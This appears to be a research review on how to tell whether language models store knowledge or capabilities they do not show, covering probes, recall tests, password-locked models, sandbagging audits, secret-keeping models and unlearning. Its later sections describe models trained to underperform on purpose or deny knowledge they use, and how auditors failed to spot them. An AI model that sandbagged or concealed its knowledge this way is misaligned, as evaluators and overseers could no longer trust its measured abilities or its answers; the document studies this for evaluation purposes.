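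This caution makes sense because each form of help adds something. The reminder does the first step of the problem and indicates that this step matters. Perhaps the model could always work out what Mary knows, but never learned that this should affect a prediction about her. The reminder would then supply the missing reasoning, and the higher score would reflect both the model and the prompt.

Saxena and colleagues also added a solved example from the same family of scenarios, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour score to 66.0%. But the right answer to a behaviour question is always what an unaware person would do, so one solved example may reveal the pattern. They also trained a small set of added parameters on the solved example before each question. Combined with the reminder, this gave the model's best behaviour score, 69.7%, but it is even weaker evidence of what the model knew beforehand,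 because the method trains the model on an answer.

They compared two trained versions of the model to see what the training contributed. One learned to pick the right answer to the solved examples, and the other learned only to predict the text of the same stories. On Hi-ToM, a test about beliefs about other people's beliefs, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.4% both without training and after training on the stories, and 54.4% after training on the answers. The answers therefore mattered, but this comparison cannot show whether they taught the model something new or prompted it to use what it already had.

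Sometimes a model does badly even when it is given the intermediate facts. DynToM tests models on how people's beliefs and feelings change over five scenes. When Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for each scene, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, on questions with seven or eight possible answers. This resembles a mediational deficiency more than a production deficiency, because the model had the helpful information and benefited little from it. The model might still do better with another format, so the result does not prove that it is incapable of the task.

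### Controls for three explanations

A pair of prompts can show that a cue makes a difference, but not why the model failed without it. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how extra controls can narrow down the reason. Its test, InMind, is about external memory systems, which save notes from a user's conversations outside the language model. When the user asks something new, the system looks for notes that resemble the question and pastes them into the prompt.

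Suppose a user once mentioned a tree-nut allergy and now asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so a good assistant would warn the user, but some of the systems recommended the usual recipe. Li and colleagues consider three explanations and have a measurement for each:

| Possible explanation | Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system did not store the allergy | Ask directly what the user is allergic to | 76% to 100% correct |
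| The model does not know that macarons contain nuts | Put the allergy in the prompt with the request | 84.0% correct |
| The system stored the allergy but did not retrieve it | Check whether the allergy was in the text that reached the model | There in 0.8% to 12.0% of cases |

The study ran 125 tasks like this on six memory systems, each with two methods for measuring how similar a note is to a question. Another 38 sessions of conversation followed each fact before the test. The systems gave a suitable answer to at most 14.4% of the indirect questions, while a simple retrieval method without a special memory system reached 16.0%. With the better of the two similarity measures, a system called A-Mem recalled every fact on direct request, but the needed fact reached the model in only 12.0% of the indirect cases. Failure to store the facts is therefore not a plausible explanation for A-Mem's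 poor results on the indirect questions.

Li and colleagues then removed the search step by having a model keep a file of up to 200 lines about the user and placing the whole file in every prompt. The share of suitable answers rose to 68.8%. This fits the explanation that retrieval was the main problem, though the comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the file also differed from the other systems in how it was written and updated.

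Some of the suitable answers may have been luck. The simple method scored 16.0% although the needed fact was in the prompt only 6.4% of the time, so the model must often have given a suitable answer without it, perhaps by adding a general warning about nuts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a system could do well on their test by warning about everything, and suggest adding questions where no warning is appropriate. They also used the same model, GPT-5-mini, to answer the questions and mark the answers. This could raise the scores but is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 70 points.

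InMind provides no direct evidence about knowledge in a model's own parameters. The allergy was in an external store, and a separate program controlled whether the model would see it. That separation makes the third measurement simple. A researcher can read the retrieved text to see whether it contains the fact, but there is no such text to read inside a model.

The reasoning behind the controls still applies. If a chatbot never ends a story with an unexplained rescue, a researcher could test whether it can give an example of one, whether it can fit a given rescue into a given plot, and whether it considers a rescue when planning an ordinary story. Shigemura's follow-up tests only the first.

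### What pairing adds to a one-off request

In a one-off follow-up, the requested items may be easier than the ones the model failed to produce by default. Paired tests rule this out by comparing the model's answers on the same item with and without the request. If the model answers a question about Mary wrongly without a reminder and correctly with one, the story was not too hard for it.

Pairing also shows losses, which an average can hide. Suppose a cue raises a model's score from 30 to 80 out of 100. It could have corrected 50 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 65 and spoiled 15. Saxena and colleagues found a similar loss across question types. The solved example that raised Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour score to 66.0% lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. Someone who tested only behaviour would have concluded that the example brought out the model's understanding of other people.

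A paired test is reliable only if its two prompts are closely matched. Adding a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" changes the prompt's length and wording as well as its content, so a third version with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I live in a small flat", is a useful control. If the irrelevant sentence helps just as much, the improvement did not come from naming the country. Prompts that range gradually from vague to specific can also show how specific a cue must be before the model uses what it knows.

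### Requested stories are more alike

The comparisons so far have tested whether an answer is right. In stories and other open-ended writing, asking for content directly may also produce a different kind of content from what the model would write by default. Mozo Quesada and colleagues saw something similar when they banned overused names. The models used other names, but fewer of them were names that real people have.

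Veselovsky and colleagues tested this with 24 writing prompts, such as a request for a short story about a boy and his kite. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt with and without a sentence naming the user's country, keeping the language the same. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they measured how similar these lists were, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

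| | No country named | Country named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

The answers became more alike for all five models, though only slightly for GPT-4o. When comparing pairs of answers, GPT-4o also tended to rate the ones written with the country named as more stereotypical. A language model may not be a good judge of stereotypes about Bangladesh or Turkey, and Veselovsky and colleagues recommend a study with people from those cultures.

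Some increase in similarity scores is expected, because thirty stories set in Turkey share a setting, and probably some names and food, even if their plots vary. But the prompt only mentioned where the user lives and did not ask for a story about Turkey.

Veselovsky and colleagues tried to bring out the cultural content without naming the country, to see whether the sameness came from the content or from how they had asked for it. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's internal activations for prompts with and without a country, took the average difference, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. In Russian, the similarity score was 0.265 by default, 0.312 with the country named and 0.283 with this method. The judge also found the resulting texts less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture than those from explicit prompts.

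So the extra uniformity is at least partly a product of the explicit prompt. But the method also brought out less local knowledge. On the questions about names, it raised the share of local answers from 61% to 74%, while naming the country raised it to 91%. The texts may be more varied partly because the method pushed the model less strongly towards the local culture.

In the two-step check, a successful request can show that a model is able to produce some kind of content, but the result may not represent how the model would use that content unprompted. A model asked for an unexplained rescue may use an angel or a forgotten inheritance because those are the standard examples. If it ever wrote such a rescue unprompted, it might use coincidence more subtly, as a novelist might. Comparing requested rescues with unprompted ones would normally test this, but that is impossible when the model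 produces none by default.

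## Facts a model stores but does not produce

When a cue improves a model's answers, the model may already have stored the knowledge, or the cue may have supplied it. Facts help researchers tell these cases apart, because a fact has a definite answer that can be kept out of the prompt. Psychologists used the same idea to study forgetting in people long before language models existed.

### Available and accessible memories

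*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) tested whether people who fail to recall a word have lost it or just cannot find it. The study analysed the results of 929 Toronto-area high-school students, who each heard a list of 12, 24 or 48 words once. The words were grouped into categories of one, two or four words, and the recording named each category before its words ("crimes", then "treason" and "theft"). The students had to remember only the words, not the category names. Half of each class then got a booklet with the category names, and the other half got one with numbered blank lines.

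Both groups of students had heard the same recording, and nobody had told them that the booklets would differ. On average, they therefore began the test with the same words in memory, so a difference in scores had to come from the booklets. The students with category names recalled more words from all nine lists, although the difference for one of the shortest lists could have been chance. The difference was largest for the list of 48 words with one word per category. Students with the names recalled about 35 of these words, 126% more than students without them, who recalled about 16.

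Tulving and Pearlstone call a memory available if the person still stores it, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the test's conditions. They conclude that a test of which memories are accessible does not show which are available.

They also considered whether students were guessing from the cue, since a student who sees "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it. For one list of 24 words, students given the category names wrote 3.1 more words, right or wrong, than the others. In earlier surveys of which words people think of when they hear a category name, a word on this list came up with a probability of about 0.052. Guessing would therefore have added about 3.1 × 0.052 = 0.16 correct words. The actual difference was 1.7 correct words, more than ten times as large.

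All the students then took a second test with the category names. Those who had started with blank lines now recalled more words from eight of the nine lists. Those who had seen the names the first time averaged 21.17 words on the first test and 21.20 on the second, so a second attempt alone did not help.

A single failure to recall something is weak evidence that it is gone from memory. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which people took three recall tests in a row and recalled only about half of the words on all three. Even recognition can fail, as in Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, where 16 people learned 48 word pairs until they had gone through them perfectly twice and then failed to recognise about 10% of the words.

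### Encoding, recall and recognition

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to language models. A summary with the same title (Calderon and Yona, 2026) defines encoding as the representation of a fact in the model's parameters, recall as retrieving an encoded fact without outside cues, and recognition as picking out the right answer among alternatives.

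The study uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. One of its examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The makers of commercial models do not let outsiders inspect the parameters, so the researchers tested encoding through behaviour:

- **Encoding (two tests).** The model gets the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and continues it. In the other version, a question replaces the last sentence. A model encodes the fact if more than half of its answers to either version are correct.
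- **Knowledge (four questions).** Two wordings ask where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask the reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A model knows the fact if more than half of its answers to each of the four are correct.
- **Recognition (four questions).** These are the same four questions with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones.

The researchers sampled eight answers to every question from each of 13 models. They ran each model with and without "thinking", in which it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They always tested encoding without thinking, so that a model could not pass by working out the answer. Each fact then falls into one of five profiles:

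| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models from 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34% of them, and with thinking they still missed 11–12%. Smaller models more often failed to encode the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of them, compared with 23% for the one with 27 billion.

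Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test or question, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know only 0.9⁴ = 66%. The real effect must be smaller, because a model that gets one question about a fact right will usually get the others right. Even when the researchers counted only the direct questions, GPT-5 failed on about 17% of the facts it encoded, so the scoring does not explain the whole gap.

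A passage of about 100 words might also help a model guess the answer. The researchers tried to choose answers that nobody could guess from the passage, and the smallest Gemma model failed on most facts when given the same passages. But a larger model may guess better, so facts from after its training would make a good control.

Models failed to recall encoded facts more often when the facts were rare. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Models also did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple choice, so the models had stored some connection that they could not use in open answers.

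### Facts the model did not encode as a control

Thinking is a useful cue because the researcher adds no information to the prompt. But it might help the model retrieve a fact it has stored, or it might let the model infer or guess a fact it has not stored.

The facts that failed the encoding tests serve as a control. If thinking mainly produced good guesses, it should help about as often with these facts as with encoded ones. Among facts that models could not recall directly, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded ones and only 5–15% of the others (5–20% in the study's main text). This is good evidence that thinking often helps a model find facts it has stored.

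The control is not perfectly matched, because a model that has not encoded a fact probably also knows less about the people and places involved and so has less to reason from. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that their questions require no chain of reasoning. The control group is also small for the best models. If a model encodes 95–98% of 2,150 facts, only about 43 to 108 are left.

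Chance may also widen the difference. A model that gets three of the four questions right and narrowly misses the fourth does not count as knowing the fact, but it might pass on a second attempt without thinking. Such near misses are probably more common among encoded facts. Running the four questions twice without thinking would show how many facts a model recovers by chance.

### Hidden knowledge as a difference in ranking

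Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compare what a model's output reveals with what a researcher can read from its internal activations. They measure both in the same way. They take many possible answers to a question, give each a score, and look at every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

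K is 1 if every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. Three scores rank the answers based on the model's output. Two measure how likely the model is to write the answer, one with an adjustment for length and one without. The third is the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

The internal score comes from a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. After the model has read a question with a proposed answer, the probe uses the activations to estimate whether the answer is correct. The researchers trained it on separate questions, mostly ones that the model could answer.

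One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
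| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. When answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" is above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" is above none, so K is 3/8. When they are ranked by the model's judgment of each answer, "Volvo Buses" is above three and tied with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" is above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so K is 1. K depends only on the order, so it is unaffected by the probe giving even the best answer less than a 50% chance of being correct.

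Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if the average K for an internal score is clearly higher than for any score based on the output. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe had the highest K for every model and type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

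Llama's gap was small mainly because asking it to judge answers worked much better than looking at what it would write. Judging was the best output score in all three models. The amount of knowledge that appears hidden therefore depends on how many ways of asking the researcher has tried.

### Right answers that never appeared

The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, even though the model had not given it in any of the 1,000 samples. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

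By the rule of three, 1,000 attempts without a success put the chance of success below about 0.3% per attempt, so asking the question a few more times would be very unlikely to produce the answer. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they always added the right answer to the samples, it reached 32.0%.

These are cases of recognition, because the researchers supplied the answer and the probe ranked it first. A useful check would be to add an equally plausible wrong answer that the model never wrote, such as another singer's record label, and see how often the probe ranks that first. If it did so nearly as often as with the correct answer, the 9% would be poor evidence of knowledge.

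### Information already in the output

A probe can outperform a model's answers even when the output contains most of the same information. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, which was correct for exactly half of them.

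A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with a score of 0.96. This score is the chance that a random valid conclusion ranks above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with a score of 0.89. The model always favoured "yes", but more strongly when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four solved examples in the prompt worked equally well.

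*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes an extreme version of this, in which a model always picks the first option, but the correct option can always be determined from its score for the second. A probe could then be right every time the model is wrong, but so could anyone who can see the model's scores.

A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on the order of the answers. They also compared the probe with output probabilities rather than with a single written answer. Another finding by Villuri and colleagues may be more relevant. When models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier that used only ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Short names contain fewer such clues, but testing the visible features alone would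 still be a good check.

Probes do not always find the correct answer in a model. Villuri and colleagues also asked the small model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. For the longer series, the probe scored only 0.58 and the model's output 0.54.

### Emphasis the model did not report

The cut-off explanation fails in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*. They studied which words a reader emphasises when reading a book aloud. A program had labelled each word in a set of audiobooks at one of three levels, based on its pitch, loudness and length. The researchers gave Qwen3.8 27B only the text and tried several ways to get the labels:

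| Method | Correct labels |
| --- | --- |
| Give each word its most common label | 62.0% |
| Ask the model, no examples | 58.6% |
| Ask the model, 500 example sentences | 62.0% |
| Probe on each word without its context | 62.9% |
| Probe on the model's best layer | 66.7% |

The two probes had the same training data, so the difference between them comes from what the model adds when it processes a whole sentence. The researchers tried to get this information out by asking the model which words would be "longest and loudest" and by having it compare words two at a time, but neither did better than the original request. Adjusting the cut-offs between the three levels raised the result only from 62.0% to 62.3%.

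The model's answers contained some of the information the probe found. Many words are prominent in some sentences but not in others. For these words, the model's answers with 500 examples scored 0.63 at separating the two cases, compared with 0.69 for the probe and 0.52 for the probe without context. The researchers estimate that the answers contained about 63% of the contextual information the probe could recover.

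The remaining gap may come from a disagreement about the task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the model gives a plausible reading of the sentence, while the labels describe how one person read it. Two people reading the same text agreed on only 63.8% of the labels. The probe learned from about two million labelled words, so it had a far better chance than the model to pick up the labelling program's patterns. The researchers say that "represented" means only that a linear classifier can recover the information, not that the model can use it while writing.

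### When a probe learns the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe learned as well as what the model stored. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising them.

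They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes seem to do equally well on parts of speech. But the neural network also learned the random tags almost perfectly, so its 97.3% on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo. Results like this are one reason to use linear probes. Gekhman and colleagues use them, as do Talman and Chatzikyriakidis.

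Random tags are not a perfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that got 74.5% of random tags right. That score would suggest the method is unselective, but another test suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. If a model's activations clearly identify each word, they make any task about words easier, including a meaningless one. Belinkov (2021) writes in the review *Probing Classifiers* that it is unclear how to build such controls for properties of whole sentences.

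With facts, a researcher can test the probe, a linear classifier, on questions that were not in its training data, such as who makes the Volvo B58. The probe cannot have memorised those answers, but it could still have learned general signs of a correct answer. For instance, the model may process a familiar pair of names differently from an unfamiliar one. Such a shortcut would explain the probe's success better than memorisation would.

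### Information the model does not use

Even if the information is in the model and not the probe, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these models with 78–83% accuracy, about as well as from models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from word representations loaded from earlier training. When the models started with random ones, probe accuracy fell to 60–63%.

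A direct way to test whether a model uses some information is to remove it and see whether the answers change. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer questions about factual statements falsely, and used a sparse autoencoder to separate its activations into thousands of features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13–27% of the "True" or "False" answers. Removing the same number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

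Removing the shared features clearly affected the model's answers, but it mostly pushed them towards "False", which is not the same as making them correct. In one set of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that some activations affected the answer although a probe could recover little from them. Later in the models, a probe could read the count from some activations that no longer affected the answer. A poor probe result is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. The probe may be too limited to find it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

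Whether decodable information counts as knowledge depends partly on the definition. Gekhman and colleagues count it as knowledge if it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Harding and Sharadin's analysis of capability also requires a practical way to get the model to act on it. A fact that only a probe can recover might meet the first standard but not the second. The second standard is more useful for deciding whether a model can tell users a certain fact.

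### What one extraction prompt can miss

A model can fail an extraction prompt that asks a plain question even when it has stored the fact, because the prompt tests recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded at least 95% of the facts in the Google study, but without thinking they failed to recall at least 26%. At least four in five of these recall failures therefore involved facts that the models could complete in their original context.

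Rewording the question may not help much. Calderon and colleagues compared wordings close to Wikipedia's with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. These tests compared overall performance, so the wording may still have mattered for individual facts. Reversing the question, supplying the surrounding passage or letting the model think made a clearer difference. These changes are worth trying before more paraphrases when testing whether a model has stored a fact.

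Prompts that give more help also need better controls. A multiple-choice question with four options gives a model a 25% chance of guessing right, and a long passage may contain clues to the answer. A correct answer after reading a passage is evidence that the model stored the fact, but an ordinary user may never write a prompt that gets the model to state it.

Gekhman and colleagues found that models were often better at judging an answer than at writing it. A model that never supplies a dangerous detail when an evaluator asks for it might therefore still confirm that detail for someone who already has a short list of possibilities. A safety test that only checks whether the model can produce the detail would miss this.

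## What a failed request shows: models with known hidden capabilities

If a model produces content on request, it can produce that content, as long as the request did not supply it. A failed request is harder to interpret because the model may lack the capability, it may have refused, or the request may have been badly worded. Researchers cannot try every possible wording.

A small detail in a prompt can make a model appear less capable. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2022 finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester whose prompts included such an introduction would have underestimated those models.

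How much a failure should count depends on how well the method of asking works. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and let s be the share of capable models in which the method brings it out. After a failure, the probability that the model has the capability anyway is

P(capable | failure) = q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q)

If q = 0.5 and s = 0.9, this is about 9%. If s = 0.2, it is 44%, only slightly below the original 50%. For ordinary models nobody knows s, because nobody knows which of them have the capability. Researchers therefore build models with a capability they have deliberately hidden, and test which methods find it.

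### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues hide a capability by training a strong model so that it does well only when the prompt contains a password. The training examples give good answers to prompts with the password and a much weaker model's answers to the rest. For example, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the poor programming answers of Pythia, which has 1 billion, when the password was missing.

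Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, mainly by fine-tuning the model on correct answers from another source, such as GPT-4. For tasks with long answers, one correct answer was often enough to recover most of the performance. A single solved problem cannot teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the skill. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, recovery took a few hundred correct answers. The researchers suggest that a full written solution carries more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder to memorise.

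Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked the ability to solve other kinds, including some locked with a different password. As a sanity check, the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on the weaker model's answers, and performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Almost any further training may therefore slightly weaken this kind of lock.

Recovery was less reliable when the example answers were poor. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their hidden level, regardless of the number of answers. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning it on the output of an earlier Claude model.

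When researchers can recognise correct answers but cannot supply them, they usually use reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model made 640 attempts, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It did worse in maths, because the locked model rarely solved a problem and so had few correct answers to learn from. When the lock made a model write random tokens, reinforcement learning did not work at all. It would have the same difficulty with any content that never appears in a model's attempts.

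### Locks that resist prompting

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) introduced a tougher kind of locked model. It is made with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activations on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone brought out the real ability of both the circuit-broken and the ordinary password-locked models, but steering, which changes the activations while the model runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning brought out the circuit-broken models' ability. The study recommends it wherever possible, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted method.

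In these experiments, the researchers knew which models they had locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people without that knowledge could detect sandbagging, which means concealing one's true ability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the study together. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tasks, and another team tried to identify those two.

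One of the locked models, Cedar, was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was the indentation in the descriptions of its software tools. Oak did well when the indent was two spaces and worse when it was the usual four. A tester could reword the request many times without discovering this.

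The testers tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses. Scores often rose, but some of the harmless models improved as much as the locked ones. After up to 160 person-hours, the testers suspected all three harmless models and were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

The testers did better once they could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer brought Cedar above the level it reached with its password. The testers ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but a later analysis found a gain of about 35 percentage points. The password had added only 13, so some of the gain must have come from something other than removing the lock. One harmless model also gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Part of such gains may be luck, because the testers trained on each answer many times and kept whichever version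 scored best on the test itself.

Training can also give a model the answer, as it did in noughts and crosses. Most of the models reached almost 100% after training on one game. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

The same method can also work much better on one model than on another. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that its technique, which alters a model's activations, did as well as fine-tuning across eleven password-locked models. On locked models released by other researchers, the technique recovered at least 94% of the hidden performance in two Mistral models but only 44% in Gemma 2 9B. A value of s measured on one model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

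### Models that deny what they know

A locked model gives a worse answer than it could. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied models that use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it. They trained three families:

| Model | Secret | Use of the secret | Best methods without access to internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about the word | Mostly ineffective |
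| Side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | Follows the instruction | Over 90% success |
| User gender | Whether the user is male or female | Fits its advice to the user | Over 90% success |

The researchers confirmed that each model used its secret. For example, the gender model correctly answered questions whose answers depend on the user's gender, even though the questions didn't reveal it. When asked directly what the user's gender was, the model replied that it had no information about it.

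A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. The most effective methods had the secret-keeping model continue a text instead of answering a question. The figures of over 90% are a little less impressive given that a random guess about gender is right half the time and the auditor had five guesses at the encoded instruction. These methods did poorly on the Taboo models because training had strongly suppressed the secret word itself, but combining several of them helped.

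Methods that read the model's activations also helped the auditor, though less than the best text-based ones. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations during the refusal may contain no trace of the secret. Finding no sign of a fact inside a model during a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. The activations were more informative when the model was doing something that required the secret, such as giving hints.

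### Models trained to forget

Developers sometimes use a process called unlearning to try to remove knowledge, such as dangerous or private information, from a finished model. This poses the opposite problem to password-locking, because the developer wants the capability gone and must find out whether it is only hidden. The ideal comparison is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) made this comparison for unlearning in general and found that tests of a model's output can overestimate how much knowledge was removed.

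Simple changes to a question can be enough to reveal a language model's hidden capability. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods, partly on WMDP, a set of four-option questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Rewording a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy more than tenfold, which is possible only from a score below 10%. On WMDP, a score that low would be well below the 25% expected from guessing, and would suggest that the model was avoiding the right answers or failing to give a usable one. Further training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance.

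Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates recovering knowledge from teaching it. They took facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten, fine-tuned the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. They chose the facts so that the second group could not be inferred from the first. Accuracy on the facts left out of fine-tuning returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Fine-tuning had not supplied these facts, so they must still have been in the model. The same control would suit the two-step check whenever a researcher fine-tunes a model to bring out missing content.

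Some unlearning methods train a model to refuse questions about the unwanted topic, often with a phrase such as "I don't know". *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, September 2026) shows that such a reply is poor evidence of what the model knows. The researchers used three unlearning methods to make three models forget particular subjects, then looked for unusual patterns of refusal. From the models' written replies alone, they identified the forgotten subject every time. They also reconstructed 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions on average, depending on the dataset. In one setting, they recovered 96% of the questions even though the models' replies had no overlap with the forgotten answers.

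The researchers had trained these models to say "I don't know", and the response was distinctive enough to reveal which subjects they had trained the models to refuse questions about. The models also refused other questions. For example, a model trained to forget the connection between two companies might refuse questions about one of them and a third company, even though it was not trained to forget that connection. The wording of a refusal does not always show whether a model was trained to refuse or never knew the answer. With one of the methods, Gemma 7B refused questions about the forgotten subject in much the same way as questions about things it had never known.

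Au and colleagues recovered the questions but not the answers, so their study does not show that the answers were still in the models. Deeb and Roger's experiment is better evidence that answers can remain in a model. But a tester who gets "I don't know" from an unfamiliar model usually cannot tell whether the model lacks the answer, has learned to refuse this question, or has learned to refuse a similar one.

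### Are artificial locks too easy to open?

Greenblatt et al. and Taylor et al. both warn that models locked on purpose may be easier to unlock than models whose capabilities are hidden for other reasons. A password creates a simple rule that a little training may be enough to break. Greenblatt et al. also trained their models specifically to do the hidden task well, which may have made the good answers easier to elicit.

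They tested part of this objection with very small models that applied simple functions to strings of digits. Some models learned the task with the lock in place from the start, and others learned the task first and then got the lock through fine-tuning. Unlocking the first group took two to four times as much data, but still only a small number of examples.

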